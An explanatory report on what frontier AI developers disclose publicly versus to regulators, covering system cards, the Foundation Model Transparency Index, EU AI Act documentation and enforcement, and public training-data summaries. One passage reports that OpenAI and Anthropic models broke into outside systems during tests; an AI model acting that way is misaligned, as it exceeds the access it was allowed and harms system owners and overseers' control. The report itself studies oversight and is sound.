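# Confidential disclosure to regulators versus public disclosure of frontier AI model details

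## What developers disclose about their models, and to whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, able to write, program and work through long tasks for a user. Companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish documents with each new model on what it can do and what they did to make it safe, but they disclose little about how they made it. Recent laws in the European Union and California require them to disclose more, some of it to public authorities in confidence. Public disclosure makes information available for anyone to read, reuse and criticise, while regulator-only disclosure gives it to an authority that must keep it confidential.

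### The details and their recipients

The dispute over disclosure concerns seven kinds of detail:

- Architecture is the design of the neural network, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. The parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network, is the usual measure of its size.
- Training compute is the total amount of calculation that went into training the model. Laws often use it to decide which models they cover.
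- Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learned. Details include where the developer got the material, how much there was and how the developer filtered it.
- Training methods are the steps of the process. In pre-training, the long opening stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and later stages shape how it behaves.
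- Evaluation results are the model's scores on tests. Evaluation methods are the questions, prompts, software and marking rules that produced the scores.
- Safeguards are measures against misuse, accidents and theft, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or security around the file of trained parameter values, known as the weights.
- Incidents are events in which a model caused harm or nearly did, or in which someone misused or stole it.

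These details are hard to judge separately. A test score means little if the questions were in the model's training data, and only someone with access to that data can check. When OpenAI checked GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, it found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally been included in the training data. The company left the BIG-bench results out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

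Anything a developer discloses publicly also reaches its rivals. It can instead inform only downstream providers, the companies that build its model into their own products and need to know the model's limits. It can also disclose details to authorities. In Europe the main one is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and in California it is the Office of Emergency Services. Developers may also hire auditors and show them material under contract. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. A developer or an authority may also give approved researchers access to material that others cannot see.

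Approval to use a model is separate from disclosure of how it was built. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted.

### Reports, cards and filings

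Developers disclose most of this information in technical reports, system cards and regulatory filings. In a technical report, which resembles a scientific paper, the developer explains how it built the model and how well the model performs. A system card accompanies a release and deals mainly with safety, covering the tests the developer ran, what it found and which safeguards it added. The "system" is the model together with the filters and instructions around it. Custom has shaped technical reports and system cards, and developers have had wide discretion over their contents. A regulatory filing goes to an authority, the law sets its contents and deadline, and a false statement can bring a penalty.

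A single published document can serve both voluntary and legal purposes. Anthropic used its card for Claude Mythos Preview to report tests under its own safety policy and under a separate compliance framework.

### How the details disappeared

Developers used to publish more about their models. In 2020, OpenAI gave GPT-3's parameter count (175 billion) and listed its training datasets with their sizes. It stopped publishing these details with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data. It also disclosed that it had then adjusted the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI wrote that its report contained "no further details" about architecture,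 model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for withholding details. It already planned to share further technical details privately with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those two concerns against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI did not name the third parties or give dates in that passage.

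Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company kept details of GPT-4 secret mainly because of competition, and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable (Kahn 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). In the same article, Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that the 98-page paper on GPT-4 disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set.

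The cost to outside readers is easiest to see in the report's main technical claim. OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, soon after the training run began. Its engineers trained much smaller models, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted their losses to the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, a and b are constants, and c is the loss that remains however much compute a developer adds. The prediction came out very close. But on the published chart GPT-4's compute equals 1 and every other model appears as a fraction of it, and OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code. A reader can see that the curve runs through the point. Nobody outside the company can repeat the exercise.

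Outsiders had to estimate the amount of training data instead. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper from the same month, puts it at about 28 trillion tokens, based on the published chart and older scaling laws. That is some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. The largest dataset any developer had previously reported held 1.4 trillion tokens. The GPT-4 report has no figure to check the estimate against.

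### A system card in 2026

Developers stopped publishing details of how they built their models, but their system cards grew longer. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic published another card for the 5.1 versions on 1 September (*System Card*, 2026) and one for the 5.2 versions in November.

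Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the November card section by section. The card has a short training summary, followed by tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons or could itself act dangerously without supervision. It also includes a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent evaluator. Other sections cover hacking ability, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), safeguards, resistance to prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads), and the model's welfare.

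These cards include some unflattering findings. In June Anthropic reported that its new model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and that parts of its child-safety performance needed work. It wrote that changes to the standing instructions in its chat product had largely dealt with the problems, and that it was working on fixes in training for later models.

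The same card is brief on training data. Anthropic described a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material generated by AI models). The earlier card for Mythos Preview covers training data and process in less than two pages (11–12). The news article *Behold Mythos!* lists parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed for the June models, which is close to OpenAI's 2023 list. Mowshowitz titled his comments on the training data section of the November card "The Usual Model Training Summary".

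### How much is public

The broadest measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many uses. The latest edition dates from December 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Wan and colleagues' paper on it in 2026.

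Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and compute), 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the researchers, who compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

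A developer earns a point for publishing information, whatever that information shows, and terms of use count as much as a detailed account of the architecture. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an earlier score sheet for GPT-4, OpenAI got a point for explaining how it curated its data, because the system card covered that. The scorers gave it no point for data augmentation (adding to the data, for instance with synthetic text), quoting OpenAI's refusal in its report to give details.

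The average score on the Index in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. The table shows the share of indicators that four of the companies met in eight subject areas, with the average for all 13 companies.

| Subject area | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | IBM (Granite 3.3) | Average of 13 |
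|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer got its data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 100% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Compute | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Capabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 40% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 37% |
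| Monitoring after release, including incidents | 71% | 57% | 43% | 100% | 43% |

The scores are for flagship models from May 2025, a year and a half ago, but the pattern still fits the 2026 system cards. OpenAI and Anthropic do fairly well on risks and safeguards but publish almost nothing about data or compute. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training run.

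Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. OpenAI had found this kind of overlap with BIG-bench.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024. The two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote the test between editions. Of the indicators, 55 are new, only nine are unchanged, and some of the revised ones are stricter. But part of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

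Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that the scores differ more because of each company's own priorities than because of pressures on the whole industry. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can publish nearly everything on the list, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small sum in this industry, and Wan and colleagues noted that developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe used the most compute.

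Developers that release their model weights may still disclose little else. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models, and they scored 32 and 26 for transparency. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### When only the authority is told

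On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. They did not publish their methods or say when they made the discoveries, and the public does not know which cryptography is affected. The companies said that there was no imminent threat to ordinary people and that the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected, but outsiders cannot test either claim.

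The case for secrecy is stronger there than it was for the size of GPT-4, since a published method could help an attacker. But in both cases the public gets a conclusion without the material behind it, whereas science ordinarily relies on outsiders being able to scrutinize results. Under regulator-only disclosure, officials see some of that material, but it is an open question whether the science is still checked if the public can't see it too.

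## EU documentation kept for the authorities

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document most of what they stopped publishing about their models. The requirement applies to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Frontier models fall into this category. Developers keep the documentation up to date and hand over most of it only when the AI Office asks.

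### What developers have to document

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, sets out a developer's basic duties. The developer must draw up technical documentation and provide it "upon request" to the AI Office and to the national authorities that supervise AI in each member state. It must also prepare a separate set of information for downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Of these four items, Article 53 requires the developer to publish only the summary.

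Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, a non-profit's online copy of the text, begins with general facts about the model: its intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The developer must then describe in more detail:

- the design of the model and of its training, with the main choices and the reasons for them
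- the data used for training and testing, including its type, origin and quantity, how the developer obtained and filtered it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases
- the computing resources and time that training took
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

The Act requires more documentation from developers of systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models subject to extra rules because of their capabilities or reach. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The documentation for such a model must also include a detailed account of the evaluations and their results. Where applicable, it must describe adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and how the software components fit together.

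Nearly everything OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 in 2023 is on these lists. A company that released a comparable model in Europe today would have to record those details, even if it never published them.

Downstream providers are entitled to less information than the authorities. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of building the model into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. It omits training compute, energy use, the reasons for design choices and evaluation results. Article 53 also requires that the information give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a developer can't treat the annex as a complete checklist. But the whole duty towards downstream providers is subject to the protection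 of trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Some developers of open models are exempt from both sets of documentation. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights along with information on architecture and use. It does not apply to systemic-risk models. The AI Office may therefore have no prepared record of how the developer of a smaller open model trained it, although the developer must still publish a summary of the training content.

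### One model, three readers

The annexes do not specify how precise the answers must be. Much of that detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

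The Code's Transparency chapter comes with a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Each item has three boxes, for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, and a cross marks who may receive the answer. Some items have two versions of the answer, a precise one for the AI Office and a rougher one for others.

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 640 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens over 75 days. A common rule of thumb, for models that use all their parameters on every token, puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

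6 × (6.4 × 10^11) × (6.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.4 × 10^25

The model is over the threshold, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The table shows what the developer would enter in the Form for each recipient.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.4 × 10^11 | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
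| Amount of training data | 6.3 × 10^12 tokens | 6 × 10^12 tokens | Nothing |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| Training time | 75 days, plus the total working time of the chips | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Figure in megawatt-hours | Same | Nothing |
| Steps of the training process | About 400 words | Same | Nothing |
| Kinds of data source | Ticked categories, such as web crawling or user data | Same | Same |
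| How the developer obtained and selected data | About 300 words | Same | Nothing |
| Maximum input size | Figure | Nothing | Figure |

Downstream providers therefore get a range for the model's size, even though Annex XII lists the "number of parameters". The most likely justification is the proviso on trade secrets in Article 53. A downstream provider that needed the exact number could still argue that the Act entitles it to one, because the Code's statement of objectives, in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), says that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The range is probably enough for most downstream providers. A company building a customer-service tool, for example, needs to know how much text the model can take in, and the Form gives it that figure.

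The rounding is more awkward for national authorities. They may have to judge a high-risk product, such as a system for sorting job applications, that one company has built on another's model. The training compute entry they read would be the same for this model as for one trained with half as much. They also cannot demand the Form directly from the developer, but must go through the AI Office and show that the items are strictly necessary for their supervisory work.

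The AI Office gets the best numbers, but the descriptions it receives are also short. The Form's example of an architecture description is "a transformer architecture", which is about as much as OpenAI published on GPT-4. An official with the completed Form could compare the size and cost of different companies' models, which outsiders cannot do. Four hundred words on training would not be enough to repeat the work or to judge whether a particular data-filtering method had succeeded. However, the word counts are only recommendations, and the AI Office can ask for more detail.

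### How long the papers stay with the developer

Signatories must have the documentation ready when they put a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text, they update the documents as the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. They give downstream providers the part intended for them without waiting for a request. If those providers need further information to understand the model or comply with the Act, signatories normally have 14 days to supply it.

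The authorities receive the documentation only if they request it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task at hand. The AI Office therefore does not automatically accumulate completed Forms that it could search for patterns across the industry. If it never asks about a model, officials might never read that model's documentation.

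The chapter only encourages signatories to "consider whether the documented information can be disclosed" to the public, in whole or in part. A company could decide against publishing any of it and still follow the Code, but it must put on its website an address where the AI Office and downstream providers can ask for the information.

### Safety reports that developers send in

The Code has separate rules for the risks of the most advanced models, set out in its Safety and Security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who drafted these rules, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under them. Signatories must write a safety and security framework, a standing account of how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and notify the AI Office of it. For each model, they must also send the AI Office a model report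 on the measures they have carried out, without waiting for a request.

A framework contains information of obvious public interest. The company sets out tiers of risk, says which it considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and who inside the company is responsible for them. It also estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and gives the assumptions behind the estimate. The company must complete a full assessment of a model's risks before the model goes on the market, and must confirm its framework at least two weeks before that date.

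Under this chapter, signatories commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only when and to the extent that this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards.

A reluctant company could use the condition to argue that the public does not need a summary. The commitment may change little for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose system cards already cover test results and safeguards at length. Those cards give the least detail on subjects such as parameter count and training data, which a summary of a risk assessment need not include.

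### What officials must keep to themselves

Article 78 applies to any document the authorities receive, however it reaches them. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and intellectual property, including source code. They must also protect the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, legal proceedings, and public and national security.

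The article limits how much officials collect as well as what they reveal. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The developer keeps its documentation for ten years, so the longest-lasting record of how it made a model may be in its own files.

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 have some exceptions. Authorities can still issue warnings, so the Commission could tell the public that a model was dangerous. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The duty to protect trade secrets does not apply in cases exempted by EU trade secrets law, such as when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest. None of these exceptions gives researchers a general right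 to read a developer's documentation.

Developers of new models have had to meet these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, notes that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Those older models include OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which Wan and colleagues scored for transparency.

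### Powers to ask, test and withdraw

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, to check how a company is complying and to answer questions. It can use formal powers if the talks do not settle its concerns.

The simplest formal step is a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request documentation a developer has already drawn up, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It must state what it wants, why and by when, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it needs information for its own tasks. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission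 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

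In July 2026, the European Commission adopted procedural rules on its access to AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request a model's weights, access to the machines that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state during a test. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't follow the test as it happens.

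For a systemic-risk model, this is far more than a system card or the Form provides. An evaluator with the weights could run new tests and compare the results with the developer's claims. But the experts work under the same confidentiality duties as officials. Before appointing them, the Commission must check their security arrangements and look for ties to AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object that an expert does not meet the criteria for appointment. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, or enough detail for another scientist to repeat it.

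If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

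Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, failing to carry out a measure or negligently giving a misleading answer to a request for information. This gives regulator-only disclosure an advantage over a voluntary system card, because a developer that gives the Commission a false compute figure risks a large fine even if no outsider sees the figure. The deterrent depends on the AI Office being able to spot the error.

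### The first requests

The AI Office used its new power within weeks. Its first letters were dated 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties.

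Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described some of the subjects to Euractiv two days later. The Commission wanted to know how companies protected their models against theft by people or by AI, through both cybersecurity and physical security. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that separate requests about copyright went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions on the subject.

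Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a letter.

A Commission spokesman said the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, put the number of companies at more than 30 and described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Euractiv gave the same number for the copyright requests alone. Without a published list, readers cannot tell whether the safety requests went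 to a few more companies or to some of the same ones.

The requests followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. But most went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the news agency Agence Europe. The Commission said it was in touch with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but not whether either had received a formal request.

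So the companies in closest contact with the AI Office may have left the smallest public record. An informal dialogue has no set form, and the Commission need not announce it. It may well be a quicker way to get a useful answer, particularly for an office whose safety unit has just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Outsiders cannot compare what the two routes produced.

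In these accounts, Virkkunen and the spokesmen described the topics of the requests but did not release the questions. They did not say whether the Commission had asked anyone for a parameter count or a training compute figure, and they did not report any answers from the companies.

### Asking for the documents under EU access law

Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents have a general right to see documents that the Commission holds, including those that companies have sent in. They do not have to give a reason. A journalist or researcher could therefore ask for a developer's completed Model Documentation Form, but the Commission would very probably refuse to release at least the technical details.

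A request to the Commission for the Form fails if the Form is still in the developer's files or officials have deleted it under Article 78, since the Commission cannot release what it does not have. If the Commission does hold the Form, Regulation 1049/2001 requires it to refuse access where disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, or the purpose of an investigation. A precise parameter count or a description of training methods fits the commercial exception well. Neither exception applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but the applicant has to show this without having seen the document.

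The Commission could probably go further and refuse a whole file. In cartel and merger cases, the Court of Justice has let it presume that the exceptions cover the documents in an investigation, so officials need not examine each one. Part of the Court's reasoning was that these fields have their own strict rules on who may see the file. The procedural rules for AI cases are similar. The company under investigation may see the file only after it has received the Commission's preliminary findings. Certain outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see unredacted versions but may not pass them on.

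A request for only the names of the companies that received letters in August, or the standard questions in those letters, would have a better chance because it would reveal much less about anyone's technology. If an exception covers only part of a document, Regulation 1049/2001 requires the Commission to release the rest. The Commission might still argue that early disclosure would harm its inquiries, but that argument becomes weaker once the inquiries have ended.

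The Commission can also decide to disclose material from formal proceedings. Under the procedural rules, it may require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a version with the confidential parts removed. It can reject a claim if the information is not secret or if there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It must first tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may still decide to disclose the material, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the company of that decision. This power could reveal a fact that a company had wrongly labelled confidential, but officials decide when to use it.

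## Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

The summary of training content is the only document that Article 53 of the AI Act makes public, and it must be "sufficiently detailed". Under Recital 107, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, the summary should be broad in scope without being technical, so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights.

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* in July 2025. The Commission also meant the summaries to help people who want to know whether a developer used their personal data, companies building on a model that want to check how diverse its training data was, and researchers looking for likely harms and limitations.

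Developers must use the template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The summary must cover every stage of training, and developers must publish it by the day the model goes on the EU market, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it significantly.

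### The fields of the template

The first part of the template covers the training data as a whole. For each of text, images, audio and video, the developer ticks one of three size bands. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The developer in the earlier example, with 6.3 trillion tokens, would give the AI Office that figure and tick the middle band for the public. The top of that band is 10,000 times the bottom. The developer also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the latest date on which it collected data.

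The second part deals with each source separately.

| Source of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
| Content licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
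| Websites the developer crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and a list of the largest domains |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Anything else | A description, for example of material that people wrote or labelled for the developer |

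A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type in the training material. If a developer used 4 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name any text dataset of more than 120 billion tokens. At most 33 datasets of any one type can exceed the threshold. A set of a few thousand exam questions would fall far below it, so a developer that trained on one would not have to name it.

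In the third part, the developer explains how it removes illegal content and respects opt-outs. An exception in EU copyright law allows text and data mining unless the rights holder opts out, for instance with an instruction to crawlers in a website's robots.txt file.

### Detail against trade secrets

The Commission required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and it applied this rule differently to each source. Developers disclose little about licensed content because the rights holders are parties to the contracts and already know about the use of their work. They disclose more about public datasets because anyone can download those. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and the Commission also wanted to keep their precise methods of curating data and training models confidential.

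The argument about licensed content holds for a publisher that signed a contract. It is weaker for an author whose publisher signed one without saying so, and it does not apply to a researcher.

The template does not require a list of individual works, which the Commission thought would go beyond a "summary". The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and fine the developer if not, but it will not check whether a particular book or photograph was in the data. Rights holders have to pursue that question themselves, through mediation or the courts.

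Creators' organisations had asked for much more. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*, the European Federation of Journalists joined media and creative groups in criticising the final version. Open Future, a digital policy group, objected to the broad ranges in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, where it said they greatly diluted the transparency needed to hold developers to account.

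### A crawl of two million domains

The template's most specific requirement is the list of websites. A developer must name the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. A domain is the main part of a web address, such as example.com. Small and medium-sized companies must name the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

A large developer that crawls 2 million domains and uses material from all of them must name 200,000. For a small company, 5% of the same crawl would be 100,000 domains, so the limit of 1,000 applies.

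The share of the material that these names cover depends on how concentrated the crawl is. Zipf's law is a common pattern in which the second-largest item is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of the size, and so on. If domains followed it, the top k of N domains would hold this share of the content:

share = H(k) / H(N), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

If N were 2 million, the large developer's list would cover about 85% of the material and the small company's would cover about half. Real crawls may be more or less concentrated than this.

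The ranking is uncertain because the Commission did not say how to measure size. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that size could mean file size, tokens or something else. A photo archive with short captions would rank high by file size but low by tokens.

A photographer whose website ranked 150,000th would find it on the large developer's list. The listing would show that the developer had trained on something from the site, but not which pictures. The photographer could use the crawler's name and the crawl dates to search the site's visitor logs. If the site had opted out before the crawl began, the photographer would have good grounds for a complaint. But a photographer who posted only on a big photo-sharing site would find only that site's name on the list.

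A site's absence from the list would be weak evidence that the developer had not used it. The site could be one of the 1.8 million domains below the cut-off, and the Commission only recommends that developers answer questions about those. The developer could also have obtained its content through Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Developers report ready-made collections like this as public datasets and do not have to list the domains inside them.

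A privacy researcher could search the list for patient forums or local social networks. Finding one would show that the developer took text from a site where people discuss their health, and would justify asking what it did to remove names, but the list could not show whether the names had been removed.

A list of domain names is less useful to someone testing for benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. Many tests are on large code-hosting sites that would be on almost any developer's list, and the domain name does not show which pages the crawler copied. The collection dates are more useful, because questions written and published after the developer last collected data could not be in the training data. The name of a public dataset is better still, because the tester can download the dataset and search it for the questions, provided the developer says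 which version it used.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. OpenAI ticked the top size band for text, images, audio and video. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, but did not specify which of the archive's many versions it had used.

In the box for domain names, OpenAI wrote that the most relevant ones included academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". It named no domains, so the photographer, the privacy researcher and the benchmark tester would have no domain names to search.

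OpenAI's answer is hard to reconcile with the instructions in the box or the Commission's FAQ. The instructions call for a list, give "example.com" as the format and suggest a downloadable file, and the FAQ tells rights holders that they will receive a list of the top 10% of domains. OpenAI might defend its answer by citing the explanatory notice, in which the Commission describes the requirement as a summary of the top domains in "summarised narrative form".

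Some of the other answers need careful reading:

- The template has boxes for "yes" and "no" on whether the developer licensed content from rights holders. OpenAI added a third, "other", and wrote about broad partnerships that may include access to archives.
- OpenAI answered "no" on whether it had trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for its other products, including ChatGPT and Codex. Both can be true, since GPT-6 Astra was not yet on the market, but a reader who stopped at the first answer would be misled.
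- For the latest date of collection, OpenAI wrote that "some data" dated from no later than 6 August 2026. A benchmark tester needs a date that applies to all of the data.
- OpenAI gave a crawling period of about March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, and it did not explain the earlier date, which may refer to older crawls by others.

The summary contains some useful facts. OpenAI named GPTBot as its crawler, so site owners know which one to block. It said it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with specialised internal and third-party models that it did not name. It hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work. It also used a US government list of piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude.

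Anthropic (2026) answered in much the same way in its summary for Claude Opus 5. It gave a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026, and answered the question about domains with a description of the material that rules out almost nothing. It wrote that its crawlers "may be exposed to" most forms of publicly available online data.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (version 1, dated 2 July 2026) covers a whole family of models because, Google says, each later model was based on Gemini 3 Pro. The Commission allows a shared summary if the contents would be identical, but a developer that used further data for a later model has to report that data. Open Future had complained in December 2025 that Gemini 3 was released without a meaningful summary.

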